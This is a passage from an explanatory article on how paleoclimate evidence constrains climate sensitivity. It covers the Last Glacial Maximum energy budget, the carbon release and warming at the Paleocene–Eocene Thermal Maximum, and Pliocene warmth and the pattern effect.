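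The 460-year lag is also uncertain. A newer radiocarbon calibration reduces it to 350 ± 340 years, and adding methane and nitrous oxide to the carbon dioxide reduces it to 250 ± 340. The two curves match closely (r² = 0.94), but they are so smooth that each contains only about four independent data points. The paleoclimatologist Lowell Stott told Scientific American, in *What Thawed the Last Ice Age?*, that the timings are too close to be sure which came first. He may well be right, but the answer to the objection doesn't depend on the order, since carbon dioxide can amplify a warming whether it rises slightly before or slightly after global temperature.

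### When carbon dioxide is a feedback and when it is a forcing

At the end of the ice age, carbon dioxide was a feedback, because it rose in response to changes started by shifts in Earth's orbit. When people burn coal, the same gas is a forcing, because its release doesn't depend on earlier warming. The order in which temperature and carbon dioxide rose at the end of the ice age is therefore a poor guide to the order today.

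The choice between treating carbon dioxide as a feedback or a forcing also depends on the question. It should be treated as a feedback when explaining why the ice age ended. To estimate how much a given amount of carbon dioxide warms the planet, researchers should include its measured change in ΔF as a forcing, and do the same for the ice sheets. λ then covers only the remaining fast responses, such as water vapour, clouds, snow and sea ice, which are the ones climate sensitivity includes.

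### The energy budget of the Last Glacial Maximum

Sherwood and colleagues compare the Last Glacial Maximum with the climate of about 1850. Their central estimates follow, with uncertainties of one standard deviation where reported.

| Change at the Last Glacial Maximum | Forcing (W/m²) |
|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide, 190 ppm against 284 | −2.28 |
| Methane, 375 parts per billion against 808 | −0.57 |
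| Nitrous oxide, 200 parts per billion against 273 | −0.28 |
| Ice sheets and lower sea level | −3.2 ± 0.7 |
| Vegetation | −1.1 ± 0.6 |
| Dust | −1.0 ± 1.0 |
| Total | −8.43 ± 2 |

The figures for the greenhouse gases are the most certain because they come from concentrations in ice cores and well-tested radiation physics. The methane figure includes its effects on ozone and on water vapour in the stratosphere. Researchers estimate the effect of the ice sheets by reconstructing where the ice lay and modelling how much more sunlight it reflected. Published values mostly range from about −2.6 to −5.2 W/m². The dust figure is the least certain because dust blocks sunlight mainly near and downwind of deserts, while most of the detailed records come from polar ice. Published best estimates range from slightly positive to −2 W/m².

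The planet stayed in this state for thousands of years, so ΔN is close to zero and λ = −ΔF/ΔT. Sherwood and colleagues take the cooling as 5 ± 1 °C, which gives:

λ = −(−8.43)/(−5) = −1.69 W/m² per °C

ECS = 4.0/1.69 = 2.4 °C

With 6 °C of cooling and the same forcing, λ is −1.41 and the sensitivity is 2.8 °C. In this simple version, each extra degree of glacial cooling raises the estimated sensitivity by nearly half a degree.

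Sherwood and colleagues then make two corrections. Most studies suggest that the feedbacks were more strongly stabilizing in the cold climate, so λ today would be less negative than the glacial value. Their central estimate of the difference in λ is 0.5 W/m² per °C at 5 °C of cooling, which averages 0.25 over the range between the glacial climate and today's. They also allow for the 6 percent gap between full equilibrium and their 150-year measure of sensitivity. The table shows the results of both versions of the equation using their central values. It includes 7 °C because some recent work suggests a cooling that large.

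| Glacial cooling | λ in the simple calculation | Sensitivity, simple | Sensitivity, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | −1.69 | 2.4 °C | 2.6 °C |
| 6 °C | −1.41 | 2.8 °C | 3.4 °C |
| 7 °C | −1.20 | 3.3 °C | 4.4 °C |

The published estimate, which includes the full range of every quantity, peaks at 2.5 °C. After the corrections, raising the cooling from 5 to 6 °C changes the estimate about twice as much as before. A later correction for how the ice sheets affected where the planet cooled brings the glacial estimate back down.

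The sensitivity estimate depends as much on the forcing as on the temperature. With 5 °C of cooling, a simple calculation gives a sensitivity of 1.9 °C for the strongest forcing in the ±2 W/m² range and 3.1 °C for the weakest.

Extreme values of sensitivity remain difficult to reconcile with the glacial cooling. If the sensitivity were only 1 °C, greenhouse gases would explain less than 1 °C of the cooling. Even if the total was just 3 °C, explaining the rest would require a forcing of about −8 W/m² from the ice sheets, at least twice the usual estimates. If the sensitivity were 6 °C, the gases alone would have cooled the planet by about 4 °C. Even if the total was 7 °C, ice, vegetation and dust together could have contributed only about −2 W/m², less than half of what researchers have estimated.

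### Why the ice age now looks colder

Estimates of glacial cooling have risen because researchers changed how they infer past temperatures. In the 1970s, the CLIMAP project mapped ice-age sea temperatures from the species of plankton in sediment, assuming that each species lived at the same temperatures then as it does today. In the early 1980s, James Hansen's group put this map into a climate model, and the simulated planet lost 2.1 W/m² more than it absorbed. No climate could stay like that for thousands of years, so either the model was wrong or the map was too warm. Hansen's group suspected the map but couldn't prove it was wrong. Plankton may have adapted to colder water instead of moving away from it, which would have made the map too warm.

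*Global warming in the pipeline* (Hansen, Sato and colleagues, 2023) recounts this history and reviews the newer reconstructions. One, led by Jessica Tierney, uses only chemical proxies, without the species counts, and gives 6.1 °C of cooling, with a 95 percent range of 5.7 to 6.5 °C. Another, led by Matthew Osman, gives 7.0 ± 1 °C for a slightly later and shorter interval. Both use data assimilation, which statistically combines proxy measurements and climate-model simulations into one map. The simulations help fill in the large areas without proxies, so both figures depend partly on models.

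Ancient groundwater provides a different kind of check, because noble gases dissolve more readily in cold water and the groundwater still holds the amounts it took in at the surface. A group led by Alan Seltzer used these gases to find that land between 45° south and 35° north cooled by 5.8 ± 0.6 °C. High latitudes cooled more than the tropics, so this result makes a global cooling of only 3 or 4 °C hard to believe. Hansen and colleagues consider it consistent with a global cooling of about 7 °C.

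### Competing readings of the same cycles

Some published estimates differ only because they count different changes as forcing. The same measurements, using the budget above and 5 °C of cooling, can give four values for the warming per doubling. The value is 6.4 °C if greenhouse gases are the only forcing. Adding the ice sheets to ΔF lowers it to 3.2 °C, then adding vegetation lowers it to 2.7 °C, and adding dust lowers it to 2.4 °C.

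In 2012 the PALAEOSENS project, a group of paleoclimatologists, proposed a stricter method to end this confusion, in which each estimate must state which slow changes it counts as forcings. On this basis, evidence from the past 65 million years gave a sensitivity of 0.6 to 1.3 °C per W/m² with 68 percent probability, or 2.2 to 4.8 °C per doubling of carbon dioxide. The 95 percent range was 0.3 to 1.9 °C per W/m². The method made the estimates comparable, but the uncertainty in the proxies remained, and a single range covered climates as different as an ice age and an ice-free world.

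Friedrich, Timmermann and colleagues (2016), in *Nonlinear climate sensitivity and its implications for future greenhouse warming*, argue that a single value of climate sensitivity can't describe all of these climates. They reconstructed global temperature over the past 784,000 years in two ways and averaged the results. For the first, they combined 14 long records of sea-surface temperature and multiplied the swings by 1.95, because in models global air temperature changed about 1.95 times as much as sea-surface temperature at those sites. For the second, they simulated the climate of the whole period and scaled up the simulated temperature swings, which were smaller than those in the proxy records.

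One study plotted temperature against forcing from greenhouse gases, ice sheets and dust. The slope of the curve gives the climate sensitivity, which was 1.78 °C per doubling of CO2 in the coldest phases and 4.88 °C in the warmest. A straight line through all the data gave 3.22 °C. On this reading, an average over the glacial cycles seriously understates how sensitive the present climate is.

Other researchers accept the direction of this effect more readily than its size. Friedrich and colleagues' slopes correspond to a λ of about −2.1 in cold phases and −0.8 in warm ones, a gap of 1.3. Sherwood and colleagues use a central correction of 0.5, with a likely range from 0 to 1, and consider even its sign uncertain. They also point out that Friedrich and colleagues' ice-sheet forcing is unusually weak, at −1.6 W/m² compared with their own −3.2, because the clouds in the 2016 study's model hide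 much of the ice. A weaker forcing for the same temperature change implies a more sensitive climate.

The warm-phase figure also depends heavily on other inputs. When Friedrich and colleagues reduce the glacial cooling to 3 °C, near the bottom of the published range, the figure falls from 4.88 to 2.52 °C. They use a dust forcing of 1.9 W/m², while published values run from about 0.3 to more than 3. Their reconstruction also makes the warmest interglacials about 1.5 °C warmer than the Holocene, which is at the top of the IPCC's range for the last interglacial. If those peaks were lower, the warm end of the curve would probably be less steep.

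Hansen and colleagues get a high value by a simpler route. They divide 7 °C of cooling by 2.25 W/m² for greenhouse gases plus 3.5 for ice sheets, vegetation and exposed seabed:

7/(2.25 + 3.5) = 1.22 °C per W/m²

They round this to 1.2, which gives 4.8 ± 1.2 °C for doubled carbon dioxide, with 95 percent confidence. The 4.8 °C figure is twice the simple result from Sherwood and colleagues' central values. The table starts from those values and changes one assumption at a time, holding the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide at 4.0 W/m².

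| Assumption changed | Cooling | Total forcing (W/m²) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Sherwood and colleagues) | 5 °C | −8.43 | 2.4 °C |
| Larger glacial cooling | 7 °C | −8.43 | 3.3 °C |
| Dust counted as a feedback | 7 °C | −7.43 | 3.8 °C |
| Gases compared with 7,000 years ago, not 1850 | 7 °C | −6.55 | 4.3 °C |
| Weaker forcing from ice, vegetation and seabed | 7 °C | −5.75 | 4.9 °C |

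The larger cooling explains about two fifths of the gap. Good evidence supports it, though 7 °C is the higher of the two recent reconstructions. With 6.1 °C of cooling and Hansen and colleagues' own forcings, the sensitivity would be 4.2 °C.

The treatment of dust is more debatable. Hansen and colleagues count all natural haze, including dust, as a fast feedback, like clouds, because it responds to the climate. That is consistent, but it gives the right number for the future only if further warming removes dust at the same rate per degree as the end of the ice age did. Much of the glacial dust may have depended on conditions that no longer exist.

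They compare the glacial climate with that of 7,000 years ago because the ice sheets had stabilized by then and any early human effect on greenhouse gases was still small. This is reasonable as long as the 7 °C is measured from the same period. Their main stated uncertainty is the forcing from the altered land surface, at ±1 W/m². Clouds are again the difficulty, because models differ on how much clouds shield the ice from the Sun.

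Hansen and colleagues also call the 6 percent correction for slow warming implausible, citing nine models that warmed 30 to 80 percent more after 5,000 years than after 150 years. But the two figures may not measure the same thing. Sherwood and colleagues extrapolate from the first 150 years to the point where the energy flows balance, so their measure already includes much of the warming after year 150.

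As a second test, Hansen and colleagues compare the previous glacial maximum with the interglacial that followed it. They estimate 7.5 °C of warming and 5.5 W/m² of forcing, which gives 1.36 °C per W/m², or about 5.4 °C per doubling of CO₂. This test avoids any influence from early farmers, but the warming estimate is less certain because it relies partly on deep-ocean records instead of a global map of surface temperatures.

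The 4.88 °C that Friedrich and colleagues found for warm phases conflicts with Hansen's 4.8 °C, even though the numbers are close. Hansen and colleagues think that sensitivity changes little between half the pre-industrial level of carbon dioxide and four times that level, so they apply their glacial average directly to the present. Friedrich and colleagues' average over the same cycles is 3.22 °C, and they get 4.88 °C for warm phases because they find that sensitivity depends strongly on the background climate. If it does, and the glacial average were also 4.8 °C, the sensitivity of today's climate would be well above 5 °C.

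## The Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum as a past carbon release

The ice ages show the climate's response in a world colder than today's, and researchers disagree about whether that response grows stronger as the planet warms. The PETM helps test this because it began when the planet was already hot and had no ice sheets. About 56 million years ago, thousands of billions of tonnes of carbon entered the air and ocean, and the average temperature rose by about another 5 °C. The oldest continuous ice core goes back little more than a million years, so everything known about the event comes from sediments.

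### The traces in the sediment

The clearest trace of the release is a change in carbon isotopes. Geochemists use δ13C to express how far the share of carbon-13 in a sample departs from a standard, in parts per thousand (‰). *Widespread terrestrial ecosystem disruption at the onset of the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum* (Nelissen, Willard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worldwide fall of 3 to 4‰ that probably took 1,000 to 5,000 years. Values then stayed low for 100,000 to 170,000 years and took another 50,000 to 135,000 to recover. The dispute over early farmers concerned a change of about 0.05‰. Penn State's *Ancient Climate Events* shows a core from off Antarctica in which δ13C falls in the shells of surface, mid-depth and bottom-dwelling foraminifera, so the change reached the whole depth of the ocean there.

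The second trace is missing shells. Seawater that absorbs carbon dioxide becomes more acidic and loses the carbonate ions that keep shells from dissolving. Shells normally dissolve below a certain depth as fast as they fall. During the onset of the PETM, that depth became shallower, and calcium carbonate suddenly vanishes from deep-sea cores, as NIOZ's *Global warming and CO2 emissions 56 million years ago* describes. This is good evidence that a great deal of carbon dioxide entered the ocean, but the more acidic water also destroyed part of the record of the onset.

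Temperature is the third line of evidence. In *Spatial patterns of climate change across the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum*, Tierney, Zhu and colleagues (2022) used four temperature proxies from 27 sites: oxygen isotopes in foraminifera, magnesium in foraminifera, and two groups of fatty molecules, one from marine microbes and one from soil bacteria, whose structure varies with temperature. They combined these with climate-model simulations by data assimilation and found that the global average temperature rose from 28.5 to 34.1 °C, a warming of 5.6 °C (95 percent range 5.4 to 5.9). The polar regions warmed by about 8 °C and the low latitudes by 5.

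Most earlier estimates were a little lower, and acidity explains much of the difference. Shells contain less of the heavy isotope oxygen-18 when they grow in warmer water, but more when the water is more acidic, so acidification hid some of the warming. Without a correction for acidity, Tierney and colleagues' method gives 4.7 °C.

The map also closely matched evidence from pollen, leaves and soil minerals that was not used to make it (r² = 0.95, against 0.70 for the model simulations alone), though only a handful of sites on land allow this comparison.

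The amount of warming at the PETM is much better known than the temperature before or during it. Inglis, Bragg and colleagues (2020), in *Global mean surface temperature and climate sensitivity of the early Eocene*, applied six methods to much the same proxies and got PETM temperatures from 26.6 °C to about 33 °C. But methods that gave a cooler PETM also gave a cooler preceding period, so the warming between the two came out at about 5 to 6 °C with every method.

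### How much carbon, and from where

The isotope shift alone can't reveal how much carbon entered the ocean and air. A small amount of carbon with very little carbon-13 produces the same shift as a large amount with only slightly less than usual. The calculation is a mass balance. If M₀ is the carbon already in the ocean and air, with isotope value δ₀, and added carbon of value δₐ brings the mixture to δ₁, then the added mass is:

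Mₐ = M₀ × (δ₀ − δ₁)/(δ₁ − δₐ)

If M₀ is 40,000 billion tonnes, roughly what the ocean and air hold today, and δ13C falls from 0 to −3.5‰, the amount of carbon released depends on its source as follows.

| Source | δ13C of the source | Carbon needed (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Methane made by microbes | −70‰ | 2,100 |
| Methane from heated sediment | −35‰ | 4,400 |
| Plants and soils | −25‰ | 6,500 |
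| Volcanic gas | −6‰ | 56,000 |

The last figure is so large because volcanic gas contains only slightly less carbon-13 than the mixture it would have to produce. These figures are only rough guides. Real estimates use models that also track how carbon moves into rock and sediment, and that start from somewhat different values.

The carbon isotope shift depends on both the amount of carbon released and its isotopic composition, so researchers need a second measurement to separate the two. They can use ocean acidity, because adding carbon makes seawater more acidic whatever the carbon's isotopic composition. Boron isotopes in foraminifera record the acidity of the water the foraminifera grew in, and researchers can use that acidity to calculate the carbon dioxide in the air.

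In *Long- and short-term coupling of sea surface temperature and atmospheric CO2*, Harper, Hönisch and colleagues (2024) used shells from the North Pacific and found that carbon dioxide rose from 1,185 to 2,473 ppm during the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum. They then adjusted the emissions in a carbon-cycle model until it reproduced the rise. This required 5,800 billion tonnes of carbon, with 4,100 billion released in the first 6,000 years and 1,700 billion over the next 140,000. For that much carbon to shift δ13C, a measure of carbon isotopes, by 3.5‰, the source must have had an average δ13C of about −35‰.

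Other boron-based estimates are much larger. Harper and colleagues cite 12,200 billion tonnes from a group led by Marcus Gutjahr and 14,900 billion from a group led by Laura Haynes. Both totals would require a largely volcanic source. Harper and colleagues object that Gutjahr's figure relies mostly on one Atlantic site close to the eruptions and spreads the release over more than 50,000 years, longer than most records allow. That is a fair criticism, but their own figure isn't wholly independent of the earlier ones. To calculate carbon dioxide from boron, they also needed the amount of carbon dissolved in the sea. They based their starting guess for its increase on release scenarios of between 3,000 and 14,900 billion tonnes, though they gave this guess wide error bars.

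Even if the average of −35‰ is right, more than one source could explain it. Methane from heated sediment alone would fit, but so would a mixture of 45 percent microbial methane and 55 percent volcanic gas. Other evidence is needed to distinguish the possible sources, and there is some for each.

Volcanoes in the North Atlantic Igneous Province were certainly active during the PETM. Eruptions there began about 63 million years ago and probably peaked close to the PETM. Magma also pushed into sediments rich in organic matter and baked them, which releases methane.

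In *Widespread warming before and elevated barium burial during the Paleocene‐Eocene Thermal Maximum*, Frieling, Peterse and colleagues (2019) found that the sea surface had warmed by about 2 °C before the isotope shift began, and that barium burial in the ocean roughly tripled. Both findings support the case for methane from the seabed, because the early warming could have melted hydrates, an ice-like form of methane below the seafloor, and released their methane along with barium. Babila, Penman and colleagues have evidence for an earlier and smaller release, with its own isotope dip of 1.0 to 1.5‰, at least 2 °C of warming and a fall in ocean pH. Their record is from a single continental margin, though, so it isn't clear that the change was global.

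Research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly concerned carbon on land. Nelissen and colleagues studied a core from the Norwegian margin in which the mud from the onset lies in yearly layers. Within 300 years at most, conifer pollen collapsed and fern spores rose to about 40 percent of all pollen and spores. Charcoal increased too. Ferns spread at about the same point in records from the North Sea, Spitsbergen, the eastern United States and southern Australia, so forests were probably failing across much of the middle and high latitudes. Dying forests and eroding soils give off carbon dioxide, and according to the University of Oxford's *Ancient global warming was amplified by widespread forest fires and soil erosion*, this may have amplified the initial release by a third or more.

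A study of fossil leaves from Wyoming, which China Science Daily reported in August 2026, found that the forest canopy at first grew denser, as expected with more carbon dioxide. Over the following millennia, leaf area fell by 61 percent and stayed low until the event ended. This may help explain why the PETM lasted so long. *Loss of vegetation functions during the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum* (2025) concludes from model simulations and fossil pollen that struggling plants became less efficient at removing carbon from the air, both by storing it and by speeding up the weathering of rock. Rivers were also washing ancient organic matter out of rocks, and *Spatial and Temporal Patterns in Petrogenic Organic Carbon Mobilisation* examines whether the oxidation of this matter could have kept carbon dioxide high after the onset.

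A mixture of carbon sources therefore looks most likely, with volcanic activity or some other early warming triggering further releases. As with the ice ages, researchers can estimate climate sensitivity without settling where the carbon came from.

### Warming per doubling

The best way to estimate climate sensitivity from the PETM is to compare it with the period just before it. The continents and the brightness of the Sun were nearly the same, and there were no ice sheets to melt, so carbon dioxide is nearly the only forcing. Tierney and colleagues estimate that carbon dioxide rose from 1,120 to 2,020 ppm, or 0.86 of a doubling. Dividing the warming of 5.6 °C by 0.86 gives 6.5 °C per doubling, with a 95 percent range of 5.7 to 7.4 °C.

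Inglis and colleagues got 3.6 °C for the same event, with a 66 percent confidence range of 2.3 to 4.7 °C. They compared the PETM with the pre-industrial climate, which was 17.6 °C cooler, and subtracted 4.5 °C for all differences other than carbon dioxide, such as geography, ice, vegetation and a slightly dimmer Sun. As a check, they also compared the PETM with the late Paleocene, as Tierney and colleagues did, and again got 3.6 °C.

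| Estimate | Warming | Carbon dioxide before and during (ppm) | Warming per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inglis and colleagues, from the late Paleocene | about 5.3 °C | 870 to 2,200 | 3.6 °C |
| Tierney and colleagues | 5.6 °C | 1,120 to 2,020 | 6.5 °C (5.7–7.4) |
| Harper and colleagues, North Pacific only | 5.2 °C | 1,185 to 2,473 | 5.3 °C (4.0–7.3) |
| Harper's carbon dioxide with Tierney's warming | 5.6 °C | 1,185 to 2,473 | 5.7 °C (4.4–7.8) |

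The gap between 3.6 and 6.5 °C comes from different estimates of carbon dioxide much more than from different estimates of warming. A rise from 870 to 2,200 ppm is 1.34 doublings. If Tierney and colleagues had used that figure with their own warming estimate, they would have got 4.2 °C per doubling. If they had kept their own carbon dioxide estimate and used the 5.3 °C of warming from Inglis and colleagues, they would have got 6.2 °C.

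The disagreement is about how to calculate carbon dioxide from boron data. Inglis and colleagues used values from Gutjahr's group, who obtained them with an Earth system model. Tierney and colleagues object that these values depend heavily on the model's sea temperatures and ocean chemistry. They recalculated carbon dioxide from the boron data using their own temperatures, and estimated the values before and during the event together so that errors common to both would largely cancel. Their calculation makes 1.3 doublings unlikely. But they still had to assume how much the sea's alkalinity, its capacity to neutralize acid, increased during the event, and they took that figure from the same Earth system model. Their range of 5.7 to 7.4 °C holds only if that assumption is about right.

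Harper and colleagues treated the ocean chemistry differently and found a larger rise in carbon dioxide than Tierney and colleagues did, so their estimate of sensitivity is lower. Their figure of 5.3 °C applies to one part of the Pacific, not the whole globe. For a smaller warming event two million years later, they found 5.1 °C in the same area, with a much wider range.

Harper and colleagues label the global values Earth system sensitivity. Without ice sheets, this differs little from climate sensitivity, although changes in vegetation or methane could still have contributed some of the warming. Tierney and colleagues assume that methane contributed none, because it oxidizes to carbon dioxide within about a decade. A burst of methane would have disappeared quickly, but a continuing leak would have kept the concentration elevated, and the calculation would then attribute some of methane's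 warming to carbon dioxide.

### Whether a hot planet is more sensitive

Tierney and colleagues conclude that climate sensitivity during the PETM was very likely higher than it is now (the IPCC's 90 percent range for the present is 2 to 5 °C). They attribute the difference to low clouds, which become sparser and thinner as the planet warms and so reflect less sunlight. Melting ice can't explain it, because there was so little ice. In the climate model they used, with Eocene geography, sensitivity is 6.6 °C at three times the pre-industrial level of carbon dioxide and 9.7 °C at six times.

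Some of the increase probably comes from the forcing, not feedbacks. In the formula that Inglis and colleagues use, each doubling of carbon dioxide adds more energy than the one before. The rise from 1,120 to 2,020 ppm therefore adds about 3.9 W/m², as much as a doubling from the pre-industrial level. The PETM climate would then warm by about 5.5 °C in response to the forcing from a present-day doubling, which corresponds to a λ of −0.7. That is still about half as stabilizing as the −1.35 for a sensitivity of 3 °C.

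No proxy records clouds, so the evidence on them is thin and the explanation rests on the model. The model's climate sensitivity may well be too high. It is 6.6 to 9.7 °C, while the proxies give 6.5 °C or less over much the same range of carbon dioxide.

Inglis and colleagues' results don't support a rising sensitivity. Their estimates, measured from the pre-industrial climate, are 4.5 °C for the late Paleocene, 3.6 °C for the much hotter PETM and 3.1 °C for the early Eocene warm period. The ranges are wide and overlap, so this is weak evidence against the idea. But it means the PETM favours a rising sensitivity only if the newer carbon dioxide estimates are correct. Friedrich and colleagues' glacial results also favour a rising sensitivity, though they have their own problems, and Inglis and colleagues note that models generally predict an increase.

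If sensitivity does rise with warmth, the PETM is a poor guide to the next few decades. Its sensitivity of 6.5 °C per doubling comes from a rise in carbon dioxide from four to seven times the pre-industrial concentration, and the world is now at one and a half times. Applying 6.5 °C to the first doubling would overestimate the warming, possibly by a factor of two. The averages that Inglis and colleagues calculate from the pre-industrial climate are more relevant because they include the range the world is passing through, and they make a sensitivity below 1.5 °C very hard to defend. The 6.5 °C figure would matter if emissions ever carried carbon dioxide past 1,000 ppm, because each further addition might then warm the planet more than today's sensitivity would suggest.

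Figures for much longer periods are higher still, but they measure a different quantity, called "apparent" Earth system sensitivity. In 2024 a team led by Emily Judd published a temperature history of the last 485 million years. According to RealClimate (2024), a blog by climate scientists, the team took local temperatures, mostly from oxygen isotopes, and used climate simulations for each five-million-year step to convert them into global averages. They then plotted temperature against carbon dioxide and found a sensitivity of 7.7 ± 0.6 °C per doubling.

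That number includes the effect of ice sheets growing and disappearing, so climate sensitivity must be lower. It doesn't account for the movement of continents or for the Sun, which brightened by about 4 percent over the period. Because the early warm climates occurred under a weaker Sun, allowing for its brightening would raise the estimate, while allowing for the movement of continents would lower it. The ±0.6 covers neither effect. RealClimate adds that the simulations come from a single, rather old model. Such ancient temperatures are also uncertain. The 2026 reconstruction from rock weathering puts warm periods only about 10 °C above pre-industrial, whereas Judd's team puts the middle of the Cretaceous some 20 °C above.

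### Whether today's release is faster

People now emit about 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year, according to Kirtland Turner's *Constraints on the onset duration of the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum*. Proposed rates for the PETM range from less than a tenth of today's rate to above it. The total mass released is uncertain by a factor of two or three, but the duration of the onset is the bigger problem. Tierney and colleagues estimate that it lasted about 3,000 to 10,000 years. The table spreads Harper and colleagues' first 4,100 billion tonnes over different durations.

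| Duration of the onset | Average release (billion tonnes of carbon a year) | Share of today's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 0.4 | 4% |
| 6,000 years (Harper's model) | 0.7 | 7% |
| 3,000 years | 1.4 | 14% |
| 1,000 years | 4.1 | 41% |
| 410 years | 10 | 100% |

A few researchers have argued for a much faster onset. Wright and Schaller (2013), in *Evidence for a rapid release of carbon at the Paleocene-Eocene thermal maximum*, based their case on regular layers in a clay from the eastern United States, which they linked to a climate cycle. Shells from the South Atlantic, measured individually, also seemed to show an almost instantaneous release, because few or none had values between the old level and the new. Kirtland Turner, Hull and colleagues (2017), in *A probabilistic assessment of the rapidity of PETM onset*, have since reinterpreted the shell record. Seafloor mud preserves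 such brief events poorly because burrowing animals stir it, and the acidic water of the PETM dissolved shells that would have recorded the change.

In 2016, Richard Zeebe and colleagues found a way around the dating problem. The ocean takes time to warm, so after a sudden release of carbon the temperature signal should lag the isotope signal. They could find no lag in a core from New Jersey, and concluded that the carbon was released over at least 4,000 years. According to Climate Signals, they estimated that the sustained release was at most 1.1 billion tonnes a year, about a ninth of the present rate, and concluded that no release in the last 66 million years matches today's.

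A more basic objection to any comparison of this kind is that the measured rate of change depends on the time span. Suppose that temperature rises by 1 °C in one century, falls by 0.9 °C in the next, and so on. Measuring a single century can give a rate of 1 °C per century, while taking one data point every 5,000 years will give 0.05 °C. *Maximum rates of climate change are systematically underestimated in the geological record* (Kießling, Kemp and Eichenseer, 2015) showed this effect in real data, with the measured rate of temperature change falling steadily as the span lengthens from a hundred years to more than ten million. Thermometers cover decades and sediments cover millennia, so present change would look faster even if it weren't. According to a university press release carried by idw, the warming at the end of the Permian, 252 million years ago, was no slower than today's once one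 allows for this effect.

In 2019 Philip Gingerich applied the same reasoning to carbon in the PETM. In *Is Contemporary Climate Change Really Unprecedented?*, the philosopher Aja Watkins explains that the PETM's rates fall as the measured span lengthens, while modern emissions have only gone up and give about the same rate over any span. The two rates are equal at a span of about 178 years, and the PETM's rate is higher over shorter spans and lower over longer ones.

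The point where the two lines cross is weaker evidence than it may seem. Watkins points out that a sloping line and a level one have to meet somewhere, and that the PETM line becomes less certain the further it extends beyond the data. She advises choosing the time span to suit the purpose, so a forecast of the next 100 to 500 years should rely on rates compared over 100 to 500 years. That is sensible, but the PETM data are poorest over spans that short.

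The argument is also more limited for carbon. Temperature can rise and fall many times and end up only slightly higher, but emissions can't be negative, so a fixed total allows only so many fast bursts. At today's rate, 178 years of emissions would total about 1,800 billion tonnes, more than two fifths of what Harper and colleagues estimate for the first 6,000 years. Two such bursts with long pauses between them are possible, but a release that was usually as fast as today's would have ended within four centuries.

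The evidence supports a narrower claim than "unprecedented". Averaged over its onset, the PETM release was probably 7 to 25 times slower than present emissions, and the two rates would be similar only if the onset lasted just a few hundred years. Nobody can yet rule out that the release matched the present rate for a century or two during the onset. People have also emitted carbon at the current rate for only a few decades. If they stopped after 4,100 billion tonnes, a geologist who could only resolve steps of 6,000 years would measure the same rate for both events.

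The speed of the carbon release matters little for estimates of climate sensitivity, because they compare a long period before the onset with a long period after it, but it matters a great deal for the effects on living things and ocean chemistry. Deep water and dissolving sediment can neutralize much of the acid over thousands of years, but not within a few centuries.

The Norwegian core may settle how long the onset lasted, since its yearly layers show no sign of burrowing. In *New constraints on the duration of the onset of the PETM*, Nelissen, Bats and colleagues (2026) still cite published estimates ranging from a few hundred to several thousand years. They measured carbon isotopes in molecules from marine algae through the layered section and used the layers to time the isotope shift directly, but their conference abstract doesn't give the resulting duration.

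## The Pliocene and the correction for different warming patterns

The Last Glacial Maximum was much colder than the present, and the PETM was much hotter. The Pliocene's warm interval, 3.3 to 3.0 million years ago, was only a few degrees warmer than the pre-industrial world. The continents were almost where they are now, and the usual estimates put carbon dioxide near today's level. Recent interglacials were warm mainly because of stronger northern summer sunshine, but the Pliocene's warmth came mainly from carbon dioxide and lasted much longer.

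For these reasons climate scientists often call the Pliocene the closest analogue to near-term warming. To test this, Burke, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *Pliocene and Eocene provide best analogs for near-future climates*, compared the climates projected for the coming decades with those of six past periods. They found that RCP4.5, an intermediate emissions scenario, is roughly equivalent to settling at a Pliocene-like climate. But Greenland and West Antarctica had far less ice in the Pliocene, and the sea stood more than 20 metres higher, according to Eos. The missing ice matters a great deal for estimates of climate sensitivity.

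### From 3 °C to 4 °C

Until recently, most estimates put the Pliocene about 3 °C above pre-industrial temperatures, and Sherwood and colleagues used 3 ± 1 °C. The figure depended heavily on climate models because measurements were too sparse to give a global average on their own. Tierney, King and colleagues (2025), in *Pliocene Warmth and Patterns of Climate Change Inferred From Paleoclimate Data Assimilation*, combined 108 ocean proxy records with 37 model simulations. Their reconstruction, plioDA, puts the warming at 4.1 °C, with a 95 percent range of 3.0 to 5.3 °C.

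Part of the increase comes from correcting for magnesium in seawater. Pliocene seawater contained less magnesium relative to calcium than modern seawater, so shells took up less of it at any given temperature. Without a correction, those shells seem to come from colder water than they did. Tierney and colleagues used a newer estimate of the seawater ratio, which raised the estimated temperatures, particularly at tropical sites.

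The sea surface warms by 3.1 °C in plioDA, close to the 3.0 °C from an earlier compilation of alkenones, algal molecules whose structure varies with temperature. Land and polar regions warm more than the sea, and including them brings the global average to 4.1 °C.

Tierney and colleagues averaged over half a million years, which included some colder glacial phases. When they used only records from one well-dated warm phase, they still got 3.9 °C. Annan, Hargreaves and colleagues (2024), in *Can we reliably reconstruct the mid-Pliocene Warm Period with sparse data*, also got 3.9 ± 1.1 °C for that phase. They preferred a set of only 23 alkenone records, and their best estimate ranged from 2.1 to 4.8 °C depending on which data they used. The two teams shared many of the same records and simulations, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. The best current estimate is about 4 °C of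 warming, but 3 °C remains possible.

Tierney and colleagues put their new temperature, with its extra degree of warming, into Sherwood and colleagues' equation and left everything else unchanged. The sensitivity estimate from the Pliocene alone rose from 3.3 to 4.8 °C per doubling, with a 90 percent range of 2.6 to 9.9 °C. They warned that this calculation ignored where the warming had occurred.

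### Why the location of warming matters

Climate feedbacks depend on where the surface warms as well as how much it warms on average. This dependence on location is called the *pattern effect*. Because of it, two planets with the same average temperature can lose different amounts of energy to space.

Low clouds over the ocean are the main reason. They reflect a lot of sunlight, and they persist best where warm air lies above cooler surface air, because the two layers then mix little. In the warmest parts of the tropics, such as the western Pacific, air rises in tall storms and carries heat high into the atmosphere, where winds spread it widely. Surface warming in these regions therefore heats the upper air over distant, cooler oceans. This limits the warming because it helps keep the low clouds there in place and because the warmer upper air radiates more heat to space.

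In the Southern Ocean or the North Atlantic, extra warmth stays closer to the surface. This weakens the temperature contrast with the air above, which thins low clouds and lets the sea absorb more sunlight. An extra degree in these regions therefore raises the global temperature more than an extra degree in the western Pacific does.

The pattern effect also helps explain why the thermometer record only weakly constrains how high climate sensitivity could be. Over the past century, the western tropical Pacific has warmed more than the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean. This pattern has kept feedbacks more stabilizing than they will probably be once the slower regions catch up.

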